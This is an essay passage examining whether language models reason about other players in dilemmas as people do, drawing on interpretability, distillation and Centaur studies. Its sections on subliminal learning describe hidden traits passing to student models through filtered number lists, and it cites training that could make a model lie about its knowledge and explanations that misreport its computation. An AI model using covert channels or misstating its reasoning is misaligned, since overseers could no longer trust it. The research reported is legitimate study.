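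None of this shows whether post-trained models have lost their knowledge of people or just stopped acting on it. GPT-4 is a clear case of the second. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 could predict another player's alternating moves in a repeated game when asked, but it did not use this prediction to choose its own moves. It coordinated much better when researchers had it write down its prediction before choosing. A model's stated preferences can also differ from its choices. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models' choices in the final rounds of several games earned them more than their stated preferences implied.

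A picture of the woman inside the model is therefore not enough to link its choice to hers. Suppose a model has read so much of her writing that it forecasts her move correctly 90% of the time, whichever move she makes. Like Newcomb's predictor, it contains information about her reasoning. What she should expect from it still depends on how it uses the forecast:

| How the model chooses | It cooperates if she cooperates | It cooperates if she defects | Conditional difference |
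|---|---|---|---|
| Does what it expects her to do | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Always cooperates | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always defects | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Does the opposite of what it expects | 10% | 90% | −0.80 |

All four models understand her equally well, but only the first gives her a reason to cooperate. She could defect against the second and be sure of the largest prize.

The two parts of a model may also interfere with each other. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and had it predict how the coin lands. In one version, the model gave 88% to heads, which led to the preferred task, and 1% to tails. The pattern held on average over fifty versions, while the pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side about 50%. So post-training had changed the model's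 forecast of an event outside itself. If this also happens with forecasts about people, a model that prefers cooperation might overestimate how much others cooperate.

Marks and colleagues also explain how two different processes can produce the same trained behaviour. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch whenever the Olympics come up to Bob, who truthfully says he doesn't know. Similarly, training that rewards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma might produce one character who thinks the other player will reason as she does, or a mechanism that switches to a generous character whenever a text looks like a prisoner's dilemma. The two models would cooperate equally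 often in every dilemma that training covered, but they could behave differently if someone posed the same choice in a form that the mechanism did not recognise.

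## Can a network match the outputs and compute something else?

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers to familiar dilemmas whether it reasons about the other player or has a habit of generosity. But they can examine a network more directly than a person, by recording the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, changing some of them, and seeing how the answer changes. Most such experiments use tasks far simpler than a dilemma, for which the researchers already know a working procedure.

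### Two ways to add on a clock face

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 58, starting again from 0 whenever the total reached 59. The networks they compared got all 3,481 possible sums right.

Some of the networks placed each number at a point on a circle and added the angles, as on a clock face. On an ordinary clock, 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock. Other networks also placed the numbers on a circle, but then took the midpoint of the straight line between the two points. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15°, and doubling that gives 30° again. Zhong and colleagues called the first method Clock. They called the second Pizza, because all pairs with the same total have midpoints in the same two opposite slices of the circle.

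With a single circle, the Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, even though their totals are 8 and 10. The networks made up for this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

The blind spot also gave the researchers a way to tell the methods apart. A network gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. Under Clock, the right answer's score doesn't depend on how far apart the two numbers are. Under Pizza, that score shrinks as the numbers move apart. On a 12-hour face, it would be 1 for equal numbers, 0.71 for numbers three hours apart and 0 for numbers six hours apart. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale where 0 means the gap between the numbers explains all the variation in the score and 1 means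 it explains none. A typical Pizza network measured 0.17 and a typical Clock network 0.85. When they cut each network down to three of its circles, the Clock network still got every sum right, while the Pizza network got 91.4% right with three circles and 32.8% with one.

Networks trained on the same data learned different methods. The Clock networks had attention, the part of a transformer that lets one input control how much weight another receives, while the Pizza networks had a version with fixed weights. When the researchers varied the amount of attention gradually, networks switched sharply from one method to the other. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that got every sum right used circles. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those methods for later work.

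Whether Clock and Pizza are really different depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons raises the scores of answers spaced at roughly regular intervals, and the right answer is the one whose score all the groups raise. As with the versions of Euclid's method, whether the two count as the same depends on the purpose of the comparison.

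A functional reasoner can treat a Clock network and a Pizza network as computing one function, like two calculators of different makes, because they give the same output for every possible input. She can be confident of this only because the inputs are few and someone has checked them all, whereas nobody can list all the dilemmas that a person and a model might face.

### Orbits without gravity

When there are too many inputs to check, a hidden difference in method can lead to different answers on the unchecked ones. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position in 10 million simulated solar systems that followed Newton's laws. On systems the model had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

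The researchers then asked whether the model had found the law behind the orbits. They trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. A model that already worked with these quantities should need few examples. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They next trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five random samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three contained a single mass and no distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

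Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network on records of games until the networks nearly always predicted legal moves. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so the researchers labelled each board 0 or 1 at random and trained the networks on a few labelled games. They then checked whether two games ending in the same board got the same label. The transformer gave them the same label 70% of the time, and a transformer with no earlier training on Othello did so 71% of the time.

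They also trained a network to draw the board. It often drew the wrong board, but one that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They argue that a network that learns to predict the next step tends to treat situations as the same when they call for the same next step, even if they differ in other ways.

This is a serious worry about human choices. Suppose one story pits a heroine against an exact copy of herself, and another pits her against a stranger who flips a coin. The two situations are completely different to someone who reasons as Hofstadter hoped. But if most writers have her cooperate in both, perhaps because she is kind, a model could treat them as the same situation and predict the stories almost perfectly, while lacking the distinction on which that reasoner's choice depends.

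The orbit result may not carry over to large language models. The network was small and was trained only on coordinates, whereas human text includes physics textbooks and many explanations of why people chose as they did. The design of a network also matters. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from a network with Newton's laws of motion built into it. A follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), begins by noting that nobody had explained why the original model failed. Still, the orbit result shows that a model can predict almost perfectly without having learned the rule that generated the data, even when that rule fits on one line, and whatever rule people use in dilemmas is probably longer.

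### A sum and the explanation of the sum

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match the computation it used. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on a range of tasks. The model added numbers using several routes in parallel, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

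A network can add without carrying by using parallel routes. For 47 + 38, one route could estimate that the total is in the eighties, while another works out only that a sum of numbers ending in 7 and 8 must end in 5. Together they give 85. The model's explanation of its method can differ from the method it used, because it only has to learn which explanations people write after sums. People's stated reasons for their choices can also differ from their actual reasons.

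In *Language model mysteries revealed*, its summary of the work, Anthropic asked whether a model's written explanation gives the steps it actually took or is sometimes a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached. The techniques can't settle this for every answer because, as Anthropic notes, they capture only part of a model's computation.

The woman should therefore be careful with a model that cooperates and then explains that she is probably thinking the same thing. Reasoning the model writes before choosing is somewhat better evidence, because an experimenter can edit the written steps and see whether the choice changes.

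### Students that miss their teacher

Developers often use distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Distillation tests imitation more cleanly than human text does, because researchers know exactly what the teacher computes and can collect as many of its outputs as they like.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained student networks to imitate teacher networks of the same design, so each student was capable of matching its teacher perfectly. For each image, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to all 100 possible labels, not just from the label the teacher chose. But student and teacher chose the same label for fewer than 80% of new images, however many extra training images the researchers added. Agreement passed 99% on a much easier task, recognising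 handwritten digits with a small network.

Stanton and colleagues also trained students to imitate a different teacher, and these students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Much of the agreement therefore came from both networks getting the same images right. Some students were more accurate than their teachers, which is possible only if they did not copy their teachers exactly.

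The students did not fail for want of examples. With many extra images, they did not fully match their teachers even on the images they trained on. Training a smaller network for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised its agreement on the training images from 79% to just 83%. Stanton and colleagues concluded that the training process settles on a solution of its own and does not find the teacher's. They tested this by choosing where the student's parameters started:

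| Student's starting parameters | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|
| Random | 77.2% on new images |
| The same random values from which the teacher started | 77.1% on new images |
| A blend with at least 37.5% of the teacher's final values | Nearly 100% on the training images |

Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights did not improve agreement between them, but starting it near the teacher's final weights did. In later work, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement always fell short of 100%, including with small training sets. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that a language-model student's agreement with its teacher was only weakly related to how well it performed its tasks.

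A language model trained on human text has a harder task than these students. Its design differs from a brain's, and at each point in a passage, its training data contains only the word that one person wrote, not the probabilities of the words that person might have written. It does have vastly more data. But if a network can't fully reproduce a teacher of the same design, even when trained on the teacher's full output probabilities, there is little reason to expect training on text to find the process a person uses.

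### Inheriting a trait through strings of numbers

Some research suggests that imitation can transfer more than the outputs contain. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student is then more likely to answer "cat".

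Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting from the same parameters. A toy model with two parameters, *u* and *v*, shows why. Its answers on number lists equal 2*u* + *v*, and its preference for cats equals *u*. Both parameters start at zero. Training the teacher to prefer cats moves *u* to 1, which shifts its number answers from 0 to 2. The student also starts from zero and is trained only to match the 2. Training changes each parameter in proportion to its influence on the answer, so *u* rises twice as fast as *v*, and training stops at *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.4. The student now has 80% of the teacher's preference for cats, although its training data never mentioned them. If the student had started from different parameters, so that its number answers depended on something unrelated to cats, it would have matched the 2 without gaining any preference for cats.

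Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, examined the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A student trained only on random noise inherited its teacher's ability to read digits, as long as the two shared their starting parameters. When Chauhan and Shah varied how similar the starting parameters were, the student's accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the similarity between its internal representations and the teacher's. In this case, imitation made the student's computation more like the teacher's, as well as its outputs.

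Tang, Anand and Paulo tested how much the two models must share. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), they used families of small language models that differ in one respect at a time, and they compared each student with control students whose teachers had no preference. For the Pythia models, they counted the runs in which a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured the rise in those runs:

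| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training text, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Tang and colleagues conclude that a shared start isn't necessary, since some transfer occurred even between models of different designs, but much more transfers with one. The table also fits what Stanton and colleagues found, if what matters is how close the student's starting parameters are to the teacher's final ones. A teacher that has only learned to love cats is still close to its pretrained model, so a student that starts from that same model is already close to the teacher. Two models that shared only their starting parameters have drifted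 apart during separate pretraining.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues tested larger models that had already gone through post-training, and found that the transferred trait depended heavily on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt opened with the same instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% without that instruction, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared when they updated all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full updates in a much smaller model, so the effect doesn't always depend on LoRA, although it may in the models that Nief and colleagues tested.

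A trait may pass between models with no common origin partly through how often each number appears in the teacher's output. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random draws that kept its frequencies, so that 7 came up as often as before but in no meaningful order. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%. Transfer between different models is usually weaker, as *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports, but it is not always negligible. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told Qwen models to identify as some other assistant. Gemma students trained on those models' outputs, with every name removed, came to rank the assigned identity first in all five cases.

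This gives little support to the idea that a model inherits a person's way of deciding from the person's text. The strong form of the effect can't occur, because a brain's connections don't correspond to a transformer's parameters, so the two can't have a common starting point. The weak form remains possible, but a favourite animal is very different from a procedure for handling dilemmas. Unlike lists of numbers, human text includes written reasoning, which a model can learn from without a hidden channel.

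### Does the world force networks into the same shape?

Supporters of convergence could reply that networks don't need a common origin to end up alike, because they all learn about the same world. If there are only a few good ways to represent that world, any system that learns to predict it well, including a brain, should find one of them. Some of the evidence above supports this. The Clock and Pizza networks may share an abstract method, and traits can pass between families of models. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) traces part of that transfer to separately trained language models coming to arrange their vocabularies in similar ways.

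Similar representations don't guarantee similar decisions, however. Stanton and colleagues compared the internal states of their students and teachers on a scale where 1 means that two networks arrange the images in the same way. The students scored between 0.89 and 0.95, yet they disagreed with their teachers on nearly one in four new images. People can also understand a situation in the same way and choose differently, and the players who defected in Hofstadter's game understood it perfectly well.

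The most rigorous version of the argument is a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). It shows that an agent that keeps making good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, which represents the effects of interventions and not just correlations. Better decisions require a more accurate model.

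The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent bets optimally on whether a lamp is on. An observer tells it that, with some probability, somebody has switched the lamp on, and that otherwise the lamp is as usual. As the observer gradually raises this probability, the agent changes its bet from "off" to "on" at 0.375. At that point the two bets must be equally good, so the total chance that the lamp is on is 0.5. Since 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5, the lamp must normally be on a fifth of the time. By applying the same method to mixtures of many different interventions, the observer can recover every cause that matters to the agent's payoff, including causes that the agent never sees directly.

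The theorem implies that a model that could forecast people's choices correctly under every intervention on the causes of those choices would have to contain an accurate causal model of how people choose. That causal model would include, for example, how much a player's choices change when she is told that her opponent is flipping a coin. This is the best reason to expect something like the human procedure to exist inside a very good predictor.

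But no language model meets the theorem's condition, and ordinary text may not contain enough information to meet it. Suppose that writers who cooperate usually add that they expected the other player to cooperate. The expectation may have caused the choice, or the writers may have chosen first and offered the expectation as an excuse. The text would be the same in either case. Richens and Everitt point out that observation alone generally cannot determine the direction of such a causal link. Descriptions of experiments in which researchers deliberately changed the players' expectations would help, but they are a small part of what people write.

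The theorem also concerns the agent's model of its environment, not how it chooses. Richens and Everitt show that the same causal model can serve any goal, so a network could understand human decisions thoroughly and use that knowledge to exploit people. They also measure a decision by its causal effects, and by that measure defecting is always better in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, whatever the other player is like. An agent that always defects is therefore perfectly robust without a model of anyone. The theorem doesn't apply to this case because it covers only tasks where changes in the environment can change the best choice. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the result to agents with many kinds of goal, with a similar exception for optimal agents that consider only the immediate step, which need not learn how their actions change the world.

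### Swapping internal states

Researchers can test directly whether a network uses a particular procedure, using a method called causal abstraction. They propose an algorithm with intermediate steps and guess where in the network each step happens. To test a guess, they run the network on one input, replace the internal state at that location with the state from a run on a different input, and let the network finish. If the guess is right, the output should match what the algorithm gives when the value of the corresponding step is swapped in the same way.

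Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers propose that it adds the first two and then adds the third. To test this, they run it on 1, 2, 3, for which the answer is 6, and separately on 4, 5, 9. They then copy the state that they think holds the sum of the first two numbers from the second run into the first. If they are right, the state carries 4 + 5 = 9, and the network will answer 9 + 3 = 12. If the state instead holds the sum of the last two numbers, it carries 5 + 9 = 14, and the network will answer 1 + 14 = 15. The swap can distinguish the two proposals, which ordinary testing can't do because both give the same sum on every input.

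The best-known case of this kind involves Othello. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a GPT model to predict legal moves and found a representation of the board in its internal states. They then edited that representation directly, without changing the record of moves the model had read. The model's predictions changed to match the edited board, even for boards unlike any in its training games, so it was using the representation to predict moves. Li and colleagues edited the internal state instead of copying it from another run, but the logic is the same. The proposed algorithm implies how a change to the board should change the legal moves, and the model's predictions changed that way.

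Together with the results of Vafa and colleagues, the case shows that a model may use a board when it predicts moves and still not rely on it when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues also mention other researchers who examined the inside of an Othello model and found separate rules of thumb rather than a coherent picture of the game. A swap shows that a network follows a procedure for the inputs and outputs that the researchers tested, but not that it will follow the procedure elsewhere.

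Nothing prevents someone from running the same test on a dilemma. The proposed algorithm would have a step that settles whether the other player's choice follows from one's own, and a second step that chooses. With the million-dollar payoffs, the experimenter would prepare one prompt in which the model plays against a copy of itself and another in which it plays against someone who flips a coin. She would then copy the internal state from each run into the other:

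| How the model might choose | Copy prompt, with the state from the coin prompt | Coin prompt, with the state from the copy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only if the other's choice follows from its own | Defects | Cooperates |
| Cooperates in anything that looks like a prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects |

As a check, she would swap in a state from a prompt that differs only in an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the room, and expect no change.

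Nief and colleagues have done something close to the mechanical part of this with preferences. They copied internal states from a model that had acquired a favourite animal into one that had not and was reading a different prompt, and the second model then showed the preference. The copy worked at many places in the text but not at the last word before the answer, which suggests that the network needed further steps to turn the signal into a reply. The experiment located a cause of the behaviour but did not test a proposed algorithm, since there was no prediction about what each swap should do.

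Several things can go wrong with the full method. The experimenter has to search for the right place in the network, and if she allows complicated enough translations between the network's states and the algorithm's steps, she can make almost any proposal fit. As with the raindrops on the window, she should fix the translation on some prompts and test it on others. A copied state may also put the network into a condition that never arises in normal use, and a strange answer would then not be evidence of how the network normally works. A real result would probably be partial. If the swaps gave the predicted choice 70% of the time, the experimenter would have to work out whether the model used the proposed step on most prompts or a slightly different step on all of them.

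The greatest difficulty is finding out how people decide. Researchers can't copy a state of mind from one person's deliberation into another's. They can change what people believe and observe what they do, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choices alone are consistent with many combinations of goals and reasoning. An experiment showing that a model carries out a proposed algorithm matches the model's internal workings to a theory of how a person decides, and that theory might be wrong.

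## Do language models choose as people do, and for the same reasons?

Most researchers who compare models with people look only at their choices, but such comparisons can measure different things. Pooled fit is how well a model's answers match people's over many choices. Generalisation is whether the match holds when the task changes. Dependence at a single choice is whether, in one fixed dilemma, the model is more likely to cooperate with people who cooperate than with people who defect. The woman needs to know about dependence at a single choice, but almost all the evidence concerns pooled fit and generalisation.

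### A model trained on ten million human choices

Centaur is an attempt to make a language model choose as people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each person's session as a text. For example, when a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, the text records, in order, each key pressed and the points won or lost.

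They then froze the parameters of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained a small add-on with 0.15% as many parameters. The loss was the same kind as in pretraining, but it counted only the words that recorded a person's choice, so training rewarded Centaur only for predicting what people chose.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Before each choice, Centaur read everything that person had seen and done so far. Its average loss was 0.44, which means it typically gave about 64% probability to the response the person actually made. The loss was 0.58 (56%) for the original Llama and 0.56 (57%) for the specialised models that psychologists use for particular tasks. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. However, each specialised model had to use one set of parameters for everybody,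 while Centaur could learn each person's habits from their earlier responses.

The researchers then tested generalisation with experiments that were not in the training data:

| Test | Centaur's loss | Llama's loss | Specialised model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines, after training on two or on more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
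| Logical reasoning questions from a law school test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Losses can't be compared across rows because the tasks offer different numbers of possible answers. Centaur also did better than Llama on moral dilemmas, economic games and three other kinds of task, but its advantage on a long planning task was not statistically significant.

These results are impressive, and the claims about them are fairly careful. Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a model that can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in words. They call it a first step towards a unified theory of cognition and leave turning it into one for later. Pirolli (2025) reports in *Not Even Wrong* that an earlier version of the paper went further and called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition. Pirolli thinks this approach leads instead to a unified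 model of behaviour with no cognition in it.

### How much comes from the person's earlier choices

Centaur's input usually includes the person's own past choices, which are very informative. Suppose someone presses the same key as last time on 80% of trials. A predictor that uses only this habit has an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two keys. It could easily beat a theory of the task that leaves out the habit.

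Binz and colleagues found signs of this themselves. For two experiments, they estimated the noise ceiling, the best score anyone could expect given how inconsistent people are. Centaur scored well above it, which is possible only because the ceiling ignores patterns across a person's successive choices. When Centaur had to predict each response without seeing the earlier ones, it only matched the specialised models and reached roughly half the ceiling.

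In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu separated the information about the task from the history of choices. On some tasks, Centaur still beat the specialised models when the text contained no information about the task. On others, it did worse than those models when Xie and Zhu removed the history.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. One was a gardening game in which people learn which trees grow well in which garden. They tried three changes:

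- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial, including the tree, the key pressed and the points.
- They deleted everything except the sequence of keys.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to choose the key J every time, whatever else the text said.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks when it was given only the sequence of keys. It beat them on all four when the instructions were removed or replaced by a false instruction to always answer J. Liu and Ding had expected a model that understood its instructions to perform at chance level without them, and to always answer J when told to. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues.

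The three changes are not equally good evidence for that conclusion. A reader can infer most of the deleted instructions from a record that lists trees, keys and points. The false order is also a doubtful test, because the text after it still shows the person pressing other keys, so anyone predicting her next press would sensibly infer that she was ignoring the order. We would need to give people the same order to find out whether Centaur responds to it as they do. The result with keys alone is stronger evidence, because that text doesn't describe what the keys do.

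Liu and Ding also report that, on every task, Centaur predicted people's choices better with the original text than with any changed version. So it uses information about the task, though less of its success depends on that information than the headline comparison suggests. The test measures pooled fit under changed conditions, and does not measure whether the model's choice depends on any particular person's.

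Binz and colleagues do not seem to have answered the critics directly. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they had not responded to its questions before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told the site that the broader programme survives because Liu and Ding tested only four tasks, but that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof. Later work by Binz and colleagues on post-training found that Centaur predicts people better than Llama does on new tasks. This finding is relevant to the charge of overfitting, but it does not show how Centaur produces its predictions.

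The dispute over history matters a great deal for a one-off dilemma, because a model predicting the woman's choice has no record of her earlier ones. It therefore loses the part of Centaur's advantage that comes from such records. Its expected performance is closer to the figure for isolated responses, which is half the ceiling, and even that figure is pooled.

### Predicting the next choice or playing the whole game

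A model can predict a person's next move well and still play very differently from a person when it makes its own choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a game in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, until the two swap without warning. Most players press the better machine repeatedly, notice the change after a few losses, and switch. A rule that predicts players will repeat their last choice gets nearly every press right and misses only the switches. But if the rule plays the game itself, repeating its own last choice, it may never leave the first machine.

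Centaur predicted the next press in this game better than Llama did. But when Centaur played the game itself, with its own choices fed back into its input, it switched only weakly, and in some runs it kept pressing the machine that no longer paid. Llama switched more convincingly. The comparison data came from a simple simulated learner rather than from people, so the result is weaker evidence about human likeness than it sounds.

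The second game used human data. Players had either one free choice left or six, and people explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices in which to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the specialised model, but did not show this pattern when it played the game itself. Binz and colleagues had reported almost the opposite for the same task. In their results, Centaur earned 54.12 points on average and people 52.78, and both had a similar tendency to explore. Part of the disagreement may come from what each team measured, since two groups can earn the same on average but explore at different times. Binz and colleagues compared average earnings and a single number for exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often players chose the better machine as the number of remaining choices fell.

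The third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, on which Centaur had not been trained. In this test, people sort cards by a rule they have to discover, such as colour or shape, and the rule changes without notice. Centaur made many more errors than people. It kept using old rules after they had changed and dropped rules that still worked.

Playing the whole game is the more relevant test for the woman, because she faces a model that acts. A model's ability to forecast an opponent's moves can differ from its ability to choose its own, as it did for GPT-4. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur only on forecasting, using a study in which participants watch others play four economic games and predict their moves. Centaur was right 64% of the time when the moves came from people and 35% when they came from an artificial agent with matching statistics. People in the original study showed the same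 gap. This is good evidence that Centaur has learned something specific about how people play, but it doesn't show how Centaur would play the games.

### The same choices for different reasons

Psychologists sometimes design a task so that different ways of thinking lead to different choices. In the two-step task, a player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet, and then looks for treasure on the planet she reaches. Suppose she takes the first ship, it happens to fly to the second ship's usual planet, and she finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever choice led to treasure will take the first ship again, while a player who plans will take the second ship, because it usually goes to the planet with the treasure.

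Binz and colleagues report that the players Centaur simulated, like human players, included habitual players, planners and mixtures of the two. Matching the variety in a population is harder than matching its average, so this is some evidence that Centaur chooses as people do.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) used the same task for their criticism in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They gave other language models a description of the task to look up when needed, but did not train them on it. Some of these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and the differences were not always statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues warn against what they call the ascription fallacy, which is explaining a machine's output by the theory that explains a person's because the two outputs match. Centaur was trained to agree with people, so its agreement is unsurprising,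 and many internal arrangements could produce it.

That argument is right about what pooled fit can prove, but their experiment is less decisive than it looks. Several models could fit the human data equally well whether none of them reasons as people do or all of them picked up some human reasoning from ordinary text.

Other critics have looked for choices that no person would make. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind and so behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. Cognitive scientists quoted in a news article in Science (2025) point out that it can recall far more digits and respond faster than any human. Such limits are part of how people decide. Someone who can hold only a few considerations in mind may settle a dilemma by the first one that strikes her, and a model without that limit would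 have to reach the same answer another way.

*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) makes an objection that bears more closely on dilemmas. It argues that Centaur performs the same task each time, rather than 160 different ones, by continuing a story about someone else who took part in an experiment. If so, a person who plays a dilemma against Centaur is playing against a forecast of how a participant would move. The forecast may be excellent, but the model has nothing at stake in the payoffs and need not weigh them on its own behalf.

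Supporters can point out that good prediction sometimes leads researchers to people's actual reasoning. In one experiment that Binz and colleagues reanalysed, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each one positively. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. This rule fitted the data better than the theories in the original study but much worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5 on a standard measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity, where lower is better.

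The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted but the rule did not. In all of those they examined, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting ratings and trusting the best expert, and the new rule scored 71.7. Centaur's predictions helped them find this simple rule, but the exercise did not show that Centaur follows it.

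*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) takes the same approach, using agents driven by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to build theories of choice from Centaur's behaviour. For each experiment the agents designed, 25 simulated participants made about 96 choices each. The researchers then checked the theories against ten experiments with people, and argue that theories built on simulated data can hold for humans. A different system, GeCCo, skips the extra training and has a language model write small, readable programs for how people choose. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), these programs match or beat both Centaur and the best handmade theories. If a few lines of code can fit people as well as a network with 70 billion parameters, a good fit is little evidence of what goes on inside the network.

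### Games that separate ways of reasoning

The two-step task separates habit from planning, and the 11–20 money request game separates ways of thinking about another player. In the game, two players each ask for a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and get that many. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 extra points.

The simplest request is 20. A player who expects the other to say 20 asks for 19 and gets 39. A player who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on, so a request shows roughly how many steps ahead the player thought. Ordinary game theory instead looks for an equilibrium, a set of probabilities that neither player can gain by changing alone. Two superrational players who know that they share their probabilities, but draw their numbers separately, would instead choose the probabilities that give them the highest average when both use them. If each asks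 for 19 with probability *p* and 20 otherwise, each earns an average of 20 + 19*p* − 20*p*² points, which is highest at *p* = 0.475. No other mixture of requests does better.

| Request | Equilibrium | Superrational players |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 52.5% |
| 19 | 10% | 47.5% |
| 18 | 15% | 0% |
| 17 | 20% | 0% |
| 16 | 25% | 0% |
| 15 | 25% | 0% |
| Average earnings | 20 points | 24.5 points |

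An observer can therefore learn more about how people reason from the pattern of requests in a large group than from answers to a yes-or-no dilemma. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, used the game to measure the depth of language models' reasoning. Across many models, nearly all the advanced methods they tried failed to reproduce the human pattern, so they advise caution about using models in place of people in research.

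Gao and colleagues compared one pooled distribution with another, and the models they tested are at least a year and a half old, so newer ones may come closer. Their finding also matters less for cooperation than for survey research, because a model could match the human distribution exactly, like the perfect predictor in the 60/40 story, without its choice being linked to that of the person it is dealing with. A model with an odd distribution could still be linked to that person if both shifted in the same direction whenever a certain argument occurred to them. The result does count against the simplest form of the claim that models choose as people do.

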